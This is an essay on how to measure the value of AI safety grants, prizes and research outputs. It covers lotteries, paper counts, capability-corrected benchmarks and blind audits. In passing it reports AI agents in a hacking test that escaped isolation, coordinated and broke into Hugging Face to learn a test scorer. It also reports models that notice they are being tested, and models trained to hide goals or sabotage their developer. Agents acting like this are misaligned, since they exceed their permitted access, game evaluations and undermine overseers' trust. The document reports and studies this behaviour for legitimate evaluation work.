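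The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit laboratory, ran a contest of that sort in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows even when a person can't check the answer. The centre received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. About 28% of entries won something, a far higher share than in the open calls.

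None of the entries solved the problem. Later researchers tested ways of recovering correct answers from models trained to make deliberate mistakes, but they seem to have built more on the problem itself than on any winning entry. The contest may have been more useful for getting people to think about the problem than for the proposals it bought. If so, counting the winning ideas would underestimate its value.

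The Inverse Scaling Prize, also launched in 2022, asked for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. It offered up to $250,000 and received more than 80 distinct entries. The judges awarded 11 third prizes and no first or second prizes, for a total of $55,000 at the advertised $5,000 each. The organisers published the 11 winning tasks so that other researchers could easily reuse them. When a group at Google tested much larger models, performance kept getting worse with size on only four of the tasks. On six others it fell and then recovered, which overturned part of what the original results seemed to show.

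Entrants who look only at the top prize can easily misjudge what a contest is worth to them. The AI Alignment Awards, which ran contests on corrigibility and on one way AI systems learn the wrong goal, advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned in the same announcement that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. A funder can safely promise a large sum for an exceptional result because it doesn't have to pay if nobody achieves one, but the entrants have still spent their time.

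### A prize for inspecting AI laboratories

In autumn 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced a much larger prize, worth $5–20 million, for getting leading AI companies to help inspect one another's security. The inspections should look for dangers that arise before a model's release, such as theft of the model or its escape from its test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give $5 million and add $1 for every $2 that other funders give, up to another $5 million. The prize will reach its maximum if the other funders give $10 million.

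*公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes inspections of AI companies that involve three parties. An independent, non-government auditor starts and leads each inspection. A competing AI company works as the auditor's contractor, supplying experts and computing power. The company under inspection agrees to let them in.

This task suits a prize better than "solve alignment" does, because judges can see whether an inspection took place, though they may disagree about whether it was thorough. But entrants take an unusually large risk, because an auditor could prepare for months and then find that no company will cooperate. The prize has no deadline, which reduces this risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also offers to check an auditor's eligibility in advance and considers grants to prepare for inspections. Without that help, the prize would probably attract only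 auditors who already had plenty of money.

### What success stories can't show

Funders often judge these programmes by their best results. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that because a few grants produce most of the value, "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its example is Timaeus, a research group that received about $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus grew and later merged with Resolution, the organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient.

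This argument has some merit, since one very good grant can make up for a hundred failures, but only the counterfactual gain counts. In an earlier review, *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Manifund credited the Timaeus grant with speeding up the research by months. A few extra months of good research could easily be worth $143,000, but they are worth far less than everything Timaeus and Resolution will ever do.

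The open calls have the same problem, since Harms may have chosen people who would have done good research without a grant. Comparing the winners with the nine applicants he named as promising but didn't fund would help only a little, because nine people are a small sample and he presumably thought them slightly weaker than the winners.

### How to run the missing experiment

A funder could solve this problem with a partial lottery. In a round like grantmaking.ai's, reviewers could pick the 13 best of the 91 endorsed projects as usual, and the funder could draw 20 more at random from the remaining 78, leaving 58 unfunded projects for comparison. If reviewers can't rank strong proposals well, as the evidence from NIH suggests, the lottery would lower the quality of the funded projects only slightly.

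Public funders have used lotteries to choose projects. New Zealand's Health Research Council introduced them for its Explorer grants in the 2010s. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots between proposals near the cut-off that it can't otherwise separate, and the British Academy began a trial of partial lotteries for small grants in 2022. These schemes show that funders can run lotteries and explain them to applicants. They were mainly ways of distributing money, but funders could turn them into experiments by tracking both the winners and the losers.

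The funder should also randomize the size of the awards, for example by giving some winners $15,000 and others $30,000. The larger grant matches the smaller one's output per dollar only if its effect, compared with no grant, is twice as large. If 30% of losers and 40% of $15,000 winners are still working on AI safety two years later, the share among $30,000 winners would have to be 50%.

Testing the effect of form length requires a separate randomization, before people decide whether to apply. The website could randomly show half its visitors a 15-minute form and the other half a five-hour one, then record who finishes, how long they take and who wins. Giving the longer form only to people who had already finished the short one would miss everyone the long form would have put off.

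Tracking the losers is probably the hardest part. Winners of the grantmaking.ai round promised to post brief public updates every quarter, but losers have no reason to keep in touch. Suppose 17 of the 58 losers, about 30%, are still in the field. If all 17 answer a survey but only 10 of the other 41 do, 63% of the losers who answer will be people who stayed. The grants could then appear to have done harm even if they had worked. Funders should ask applicants to agree to a follow-up when they apply, pay them a little for answering, and check public records for those who don't. They should also ask losers whether they found money elsewhere.

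### Why one small round is not enough

Suppose the funder wants to know whether a grant raises the share of people still working on AI safety from 30% to 45%, which would be a large effect. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With shares p and q in two groups of equal size, that requires

people per group = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (p − q)².

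Reliably detecting a difference between 30% and 45% would take about 160 winners and 160 losers. A single round with 20 winners and 58 losers could reliably detect only a gap of about 35 percentage points. Six such rounds would be enough to detect the 15-point gap, because their 348 losers would make up for having only 120 winners. At $1 million each, those rounds would cost $6 million in awards, although the funder would have spent most of that on grants anyway.

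Other questions need very different numbers of people:

| Question | Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Does a grant keep people in the field? | 30% or 45% | 160 |
| Does a much smaller grant do so? | 30% or 35% | 1,372 |
| Is a $30,000 grant twice as effective as a $15,000 one? | 40% or 50% | 384 |
| Does a longer form put people off? | 60% or 50% finish it | 384 |

One large round could answer the question about forms, which requires 768 people to start an application. If 55% of those who started finished, a round with 581 finished applications would have had more than 1,000 people start one. The question about award size would take 768 randomly chosen winners, or about 38 rounds with 20 winners each, so small funders would have to agree on the same rules and combine their results.

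Exceptional results are even harder to study. In the NIH data, the standard deviation of citations per grant was about twice the average. If the results of AI safety grants vary as much, a trial would need about 1,570 people in each group to detect a 20% increase in the average. Harms says he looks for rare big successes instead of many modest ones. That is reasonable, but a small trial could miss most of what he is trying to buy. Such a trial is more likely to show whether grants help people stay in the field than whether they lead to breakthroughs.

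BlueDot is probably in the best position to start, because it made nearly all of its 1,276 grants in 2026. If it had awarded a quarter of them by lottery and tracked an equal number of applicants who lost, it would have had about 320 people in each group, enough to detect a rise from 30% to about 41%. But many of its grants are so small that their effect may be closer to five percentage points. To detect that, BlueDot would need several years of results or partners willing to use the same design.

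## What do publication and patent counts miss in AI safety?

Researchers publish thousands of AI safety papers a year, and safety's share of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Paper counts are a reasonable guide to academic research on subjects like interpretability, but they leave out many results, including company reports, withheld findings and prevented accidents. AI systems can also now write papers very cheaply, so paper counts are becoming a worse guide even to academic work.

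### How many AI safety papers are there?

The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 English-language AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research. The newer tables in ETO's *AI safety* cover 2019 to 2024. They list 11,829 articles with American authors, or 21% of the total, which implies a total of about 56,000.

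ETO defines safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with few harmful side effects. This includes explaining a model's decisions, reducing bias and making systems cope with bad data, so many of the articles have little to do with highly capable AI. According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to train a classifier. Other researchers labelled 256 of the same articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time.

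In tests, the classifier found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it labelled as safety were about safety. If it did equally well on the 56,000, about 41,000 of them are about safety, 15,000 aren't, and it missed another 10,000. The true total would then be about 51,000. The errors nearly cancel in the total, but they could badly distort a comparison between two small groups of researchers.

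Other counts use narrower definitions. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used a similar method on a wider set of conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) covers only papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and separates universities from companies.

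| Count | Papers covered | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 2% |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| *Real-World Gaps*, universities | Generative AI, January 2020–March 2025 | 438 | 13.9% |
| *Real-World Gaps*, companies | Generative AI, January 2020–March 2025 | 255 | 20.0% |

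ETO defines safety very broadly but still reports the lowest share, because it measures safety as a share of research on every use of AI, including a huge literature on medicine. Estimates that 2% or 20% of AI research is about safety could both be right, depending on what they count.

The trend is more reliable than the level. Silva's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and the share at the three conferences rose from 0.7% to 6.1% over the same years. The two counts cover some of the same conferences and both use language models to read abstracts, so they may contain the same errors. Part of the rise could also come from researchers describing familiar work as safety now that the subject is popular.

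### Patents reward exclusion

No one seems to have published a count of AI safety patents. ETO tracks which articles patents cite, but its database doesn't contain the patents themselves. Counts of AI patents in general are a poor substitute. WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* lists SoftBank, Tencent and China's state electricity grid company among the ten largest owners of generative AI patents in 2025, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The leading country also depends on the measure. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025) found that China had the most AI patents, but that American patents were the most influential, judged by citations.

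A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but a safety method usually does the most good when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of a serious accident this year, so the chance of at least one accident is 41%. One of them then invents a method that halves the risk for any developer that uses it. If only the inventor uses the method, the chance of at least one accident falls to 38%, and if all five do, it falls to 23%. Yet the method adds to the patent count only if the inventor patents it, even if the inventor then keeps rivals from using it.

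Patents don't have to work this way, because the owner has to publish the method to get the patent and can then license it to everybody. *Exploring Patent Pools as a Regulatory Tool for Managing AI-Related Patents* (Kasap, 2026) examines whether pools, in which several owners license their patents together, could help make AI trustworthy. But a patent count would still show only that somebody owned the method, and a funder would want to know how many developers used it. Patents were a more natural measure in Aghion and colleagues' study of American universities, which was about innovation in general.

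### Results that never reach a journal or conference

ETO's database includes preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Conference counts leave them out, which can exclude a large share of the research. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies related to safety cases, which are organised arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Of these studies, 71 were journal articles or conference papers and 35 were preprints.

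Publication and patent counts usually omit forum posts, company reports and system cards. A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, risks and test results. A count of papers does not include OpenAI's 81-page card for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most counts also omit the Frontier Risk Report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The report documented dozens of incidents of AI misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

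Some subjects barely appear in the counts as a result. Only 9 of the 2,328 conference papers were about control, which is research on how to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Yet Redwood Research, best known for its work on control, was recommended for more than $70 million in 2026. Comments on *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* similarly describe counting companies' papers as crude, because it ignores quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper.

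Counting papers can also make a funder look misleadingly expensive. Of the conference papers, 120 acknowledge Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient gave $203 million to technical safety research in 2024 and 2025 alone. Even if that money funded all 120 papers, each would have cost about $1.7 million. The count probably misses some acknowledgements, and recent grants haven't had time to produce many papers. Much of the money also pays for things other than conference papers, such as software, training and advice to developers.

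ETO deliberately excludes research agendas from its definition of safety research, and an article is less likely to qualify if its main contribution is to define a new problem or if it concerns public policy. For example, the Alignment Research Center's influential statement of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge might not qualify.

### Findings that companies or researchers withhold

Companies have commercial reasons to keep results to themselves. ETO warns that commercial research may never be published, and says it cannot know how much is unpublished. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* claims that leading AI companies publish little of their safety work. An online comment is weak evidence, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim.

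An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 provides firmer evidence. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI let outside researchers investigate but kept the right to remove non-public information from their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The private version contained more than 100 quotes from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, to protect its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

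Researchers also withhold findings that could help someone cause harm. If a test shows that a model can give a beginner useful instructions for making a dangerous virus, it may be most valuable to warn the developer privately. Only 3 of the 2,328 conference papers were about biological risk. Secrecy may be part of the reason, although specialists in biology also publish elsewhere. A funder that judged grantees by their papers would give them a reason to publish results they should keep private.

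### Slow publication

Publication databases lag years behind AI models. In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* described new data that end in 2024, so evaluators using those data can't see the results of a grant made in 2025.

Even preprints can be slightly out of date when they appear. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents based mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. When they published the results in August 2026, they were already planning to repeat the tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5. A year of journal review would have made their results much less useful to anyone deciding how far to trust current agents. Delay matters most for tests of particular models, since research that explains why a training method fails may stay useful longer.

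### Prevented harm and negative results

When safety work prevents an incident, it leaves nothing to count. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote in a letter to OpenAI that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let its tests continue both times. If it had stopped them, the attack might not have happened, and the researchers who built the warning system would have had no famous incident to point to.

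Accident statistics can't easily measure what publication and patent counts miss. To show reliably that a method lowers a developer's yearly chance of a serious accident from 10% to 5%, a study would need about 430 developer-years with the method and another 430 without it (by the earlier formula for comparing two groups). With ten developers, that would take 86 years.

Negative results are also hard to count because researchers have trouble publishing them. A report that a safety method failed can save others months of work, but reviewers often can't tell whether the method was bad or the experiment was too weak. Kirgis and colleagues found this problem in papers by AI agents, which tested ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented the lack of an effect as important. The reviewers were right to object to those papers, but similar doubts can keep sound negative results from being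 published.

### Citations reward methods that improve products

Articles in ETO's earlier safety count averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general. This could mean that safety research is unusually good, but citations also go to methods that help people build better products.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and training rewards the first model for answers that the second rates highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of the method as a way to teach AI systems goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down.

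OpenAI later applied the 2017 paper's method to language models. In early 2022, it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released later that year, used the same approach. A researcher who cites the paper today may want to make a model safer, more pleasant to use or better at following instructions, and the citation count doesn't distinguish between these aims.

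The method's commercial value also did some good for safety, because developers quickly adopted it when they might have ignored a method that only made their products slower. But a funder can't tell from the citations how much safer the method made AI systems, or how much it sped up the development of more capable ones. Citations can also understate the value of control research, because it mainly adds checks to a system and most developers of ordinary products have little reason to cite it. Training methods for alignment account for 457 of the conference papers, about 50 times as many as control. This is probably partly because they are useful in products, though control is also a much younger subject.

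### What AI-written papers do to the count

Counting papers as a measure of research output has always depended on papers being hard to write. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took roughly as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's most expensive service.

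The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 744 safety papers in all of 2025. If a company released 722 safety manuscripts in one day, a count that included preprints would show a large jump in output before anyone knew whether the work was any good. The size of the jump would also depend on the unit counted, because OpenAI's 722 manuscripts cover only 372 groups of results.

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that ruined its argument and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*). These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but few people could have checked the rest so quickly. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians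 in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one paper so hard to understand that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language, and OpenAI supplied formal versions of many of its proofs. Most safety claims have no equivalent check. A computer can confirm that an experiment's code runs, but not that the experiment shows whether a model would deceive its developer.

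Kirgis and colleagues looked at the quality of AI-written research more directly. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and a $3,000 budget for model usage. The agents did all the engineering without help and produced complete papers. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

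Each agent spent less than $1,500 of its $3,000, not counting other computing the experiments needed. Jacob and Lefgren found that one additional publication cost NIH about $1.7 million. Counting papers per dollar would make the agents look more than 1,000 times as productive as NIH funding, even though neither paper was good enough to publish.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. A second test, with a different model, ran into similar problems, but newer models may do better. If they do, the papers will be worth more, but their number will still depend largely on how much computing power someone buys.

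Counting only accepted papers helps, but an author can get around that by submitting more. Suppose a weak AI-written paper costs $1,500 and has a 5% chance of acceptance. One hundred submissions would cost $150,000 and yield five accepted papers on average, and the author would not have to mention the rejections. Reviewers would also have 100 more papers to read, which could make their decisions on other authors' papers less accurate.

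### METR's investigation, as the counts would record it

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how an important result can add nothing to publication and patent counts. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. On 26 August 2026, 44 days after the period they had studied, they published a report that was 91 pages long, according to Platformer.

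They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Guarding the answers more carefully would therefore not be enough to prevent another attack, because it alone would not remove the main motive.

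The report is neither a journal article nor a conference paper, and it led to no patent. ETO's current data stop in 2024, and later editions might also omit a report on an organisation's website. By most publication counts, the investigation's output per dollar was therefore zero.

Members of Congress soon used the report. A week after publication, Casar cited it in his letter, repeated its figures and asked OpenAI for more information. A week later, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited it in the first footnote of his own letter arguing for compulsory independent audits. One of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, was also due to brief lawmakers, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus*. Citation databases wouldn't normally include either letter or the briefing.

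METR deserves only part of the credit for this attention. Casar first wrote to OpenAI on 10 August, before the report came out, and OpenAI published its own account on the same day as METR. The report probably gave lawmakers figures from outside the company and made their questions more specific.

Political attention also doesn't show that the report was right or complete. Casar complained that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and limited the dates they could study, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also calls the investigation incomplete. METR says it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse the records. It also admits that it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when making some drafting decisions. Independent reviewers might have caught mistakes or questioned those decisions. A funder that counted mentions in Congress instead of journal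 citations would still have a flawed measure.

### Where counts are still useful

Counts are cheap to produce, and anyone can check them if the method is public. The conference count described above had support from BlueDot's small Rapid Grants, and its creators published their data and instructions. Evaluators can also compare one year with the next if the definition stays the same. An expert's opinion of a grantee is harder to check and may depend on whether the two are friends.

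Peer review also makes a list of accepted papers more informative than a list of preprints. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Random selection would do worse. If a conference accepted 25% of papers at random, two draws would disagree on 37.5% of the papers, and the second would reject 75% of those the first accepted. Peer review is therefore noisy but still removes some weak work, and the noise matters less when an evaluator compares hundreds of papers instead of two or three.

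Counts are most useful for research whose main product is an academic paper, such as interpretability, which has 657 conference papers, and adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them), which has 298. An evaluator could reasonably use accepted papers to compare two large university programmes in either subject. AI control has only nine papers, so three more or fewer could easily be due to chance. Counts are also a poor guide to incident investigations, private testing and advice to governments, however much money goes into them.

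The count may be most useful to a funder for showing how much research happens without its money. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to an organisation or funder on a list of known safety groups. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers that the count's creators could check had such a link, leaving about 84% with no visible connection to these groups. The list is incomplete, and earlier grants may have helped draw in the newcomers, but a funder still shouldn't take credit for the whole field's growth.

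These uses become less reliable once money depends on the count, because researchers can split one result into several papers or add safety language to an abstract. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) classifies papers by keyword and counts one as purely about safety only if it contains safety terms and no ethics terms, so a single word can change a paper's category. A funder can learn more from counts if it doesn't use them to decide who gets the next grant.

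## Which measures suit AI safety research better?

The best measure depends on the type of AI safety research. For work on making models behave better, the most useful evidence is a fall in failures on tests the researchers never saw, as long as the fall isn't just due to the model becoming more capable. For interpretability, a suitable test is whether researchers can find flaws deliberately planted in a model. Assessments of theory and governance research rely more on expert judgement and on who uses the results. Researchers can game all of these measures, and a large award gives them more reason to try.

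### Safety scores corrected for general capability

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how safely a model behaves, such as a set of harmful requests that it should refuse. An evaluator could credit a project with the points it adds to the score, but a developer can raise many of these scores by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title word for presenting such gains as safety progress, and test which benchmarks make this possible.

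They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the tests on the same scale, found the weighted combination that best separated the models, and used it as each model's capability score. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if they match exactly and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

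| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral judgements | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups of people alike in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31% |
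| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, though, because random scores would also correlate weakly with it.

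The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, and it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A second score, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy.

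Later work suggests that capability still does not fully predict safety in current models. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) tests how models deal with human rights in everyday life. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on harm, where a higher score is safer. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than higher capability alone would predict, which is the kind of gain a corrected score should count.

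But the size of the correction depends a lot on which models are compared. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are safe. Across the first nine models, general knowledge correlated at 0.85 with the share of harmless records that a model correctly judged safe. Across 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. An evaluator who had stopped at nine would have discounted most of a project's gain on this measure as a by-product of capability.

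### Two $500,000 projects

To correct a project's score, an evaluator needs to know how many safety points usually come with each point of capability:

corrected gain = measured gain − (safety points per capability point × capability gain).

Suppose that on some benchmark, each one-point gain in capability predicts a two-point gain in the safety score. Projects A and B each cost $500,000. A raises the safety score by 15 points but also raises capability by 6 points, which predicts 12 of the 15. B raises the safety score by 8 points and leaves capability unchanged.

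| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain | 15 | 8 |
| Gain predicted by capability | 12 | 0 |
| Corrected gain | 3 | 8 |
| Measured gain per $100,000 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Corrected gain per $100,000 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

A looks almost twice as productive as B before the correction and less than half as productive after it. The new ranking holds only if several assumptions are roughly true.

The correction assumes that a pattern across different models also applies when one project changes one model. More capable models often come from richer developers, who may also spend more on safety training, so the figure of 2 may include the effects of that training. Ren and colleagues' correlations can't supply this figure either, because they use rankings, which don't show how far apart the scores are. In this example, A would still come second unless capability really predicted fewer than 7 of its 15 points,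 so the evaluator has some room for error.

It also assumes that safety gained through capability is worth nothing to the funder, which is reasonable if developers would have built the more capable model anyway. If the funder instead values each of those 12 points at 42% of an ordinary safety point, A and B are about equal (3 + 0.42 × 12 ≈ 8). A higher figure seems hard to defend, because greater capability also brings new dangers, as the biosecurity row shows.

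Finally, the correction can't fix a test that measures the wrong thing. It also treats all points as equal, even though moving a model from 90 to 98 may be much harder, or much more important, than moving it from 50 to 58.

A researcher could also exploit the formula. Suppose a project leaves the safety score unchanged but lowers the model's capability by 4 points. The formula predicts an 8-point fall in safety, so the project gets a corrected gain of 8, the same as B. A funder can prevent this by rejecting any project that noticeably damages capability.

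The underlying benchmark may also have loopholes. R-Judge's main score combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, and 52.7% of its warnings are right because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its score is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.69. Wang and colleagues found that this was higher than the scores of five of 21 real models, all of which could at least partly tell safe records from unsafe ones.

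Even a well-designed test gives little information if the model recognises it as a test. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the outside tester Apollo Research noticed that Claude 4.6 often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and concluded that the test results weren't reliable evidence of how well aligned the model was. Combining benchmarks doesn't automatically solve these problems. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues studied eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and warn that benchmarks duplicate one another, so an average can count the same weakness several times.

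### Finding a flaw that someone else planted

In a blind audit, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw and another team tries to find it. The evaluator knows what the flaw is, which is rarely the case with a real model. The measure is the share of planted flaws that the auditors find.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The teams studied the model's internal activity, its answers and its training data. Three succeeded, according to Techzine. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. More attempts by the same teams wouldn't narrow this range, because people who know the answer can't repeat the test.

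AI agents can play the same game many times from a fresh start. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it 42% of the time. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other flaws.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a benchmark, *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making 10 guesses each time. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many text fragments for the suspect model to continue, raised the success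 rate to 58.0%.

That gain of 22.5 percentage points is close to what a funder wants to know, because only the tool changed. If the tool had cost $450,000 to develop, the funder would have paid $20,000 for each extra point. The comparison can also reveal tools that sound useful but aren't. Sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability method that breaks a model's activity into recognisable features, gave little benefit. A method meant to push models towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

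The results depend on how the researchers planted the flaw. The best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time on one group of models trained on documents describing the flaw, but it helped much less with models trained on example conversations. Nobody knows which method produces flaws more like those that arise by accident, so the evaluator should report the results for each method separately.

Auditors can game this measure by guessing what kind of flaw a researcher would plant, especially if they get 10 guesses. A team that plants its own flaws can also make them easy to find. An outsider should choose the flaws and include some models that have none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an AI agent identified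 all three saboteurs and didn't accuse the harmless models. Someone who knew there were three saboteurs would have had a one in ten chance of guessing them all. The task was also fairly easy because the saboteurs hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing.

### Failures reduced on tests kept back from the researchers

Another measure is how much a project reduces a particular failure, such as lying under pressure, on a test that the researchers didn't use while developing their method. The share of the gap closed is

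(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score).

A method that raises a score from 40% to 70% closes half the gap to 100%.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) used this measure to compare AI agents with people. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, privacy violations and obedience to instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes. Then they checked the scores and tried again.

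Chen and colleagues ranked the methods on three to five tests per failure, using the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. A method that closes 60% of the gap on each of three tests scores 60%. One that closes 90% on two tests and nothing on the third scores zero, although its ordinary average is also 60%. This makes it harder for a method to succeed by mastering one test. They also rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability.

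Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains persisted when the researchers applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For seven of the failures, 28 safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas and produced 30 in total. They had worked in the field for 2.5 years on average. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But only the agents could learn from their results, so the study doesn't show that agents are better researchers. In its summary, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with an average of 20% for six people's ideas. It also says the agents' best method did only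 20% better than the best human one, which is a much smaller gap.

### What the automated research cost

Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960 per failure. The human ideas cost up to about $5,100 per failure (30 ideas × 8 hours × $150 ÷ 7).

The $4 leaves out the computers that trained the models and the time of the people who built and checked the tests. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* gives a fuller cost for an earlier experiment, in which agents looked for ways to train a strong model with help from a weaker one. Those agents cost $22 an hour including training, or about $18,000 in total. At that rate, five agents would cost $5,280 per failure, roughly the same as the people. The comparison is rough because the two experiments trained different models on different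 tasks. The agents probably did give more results for the money, but the hourly rates greatly exaggerate their advantage.

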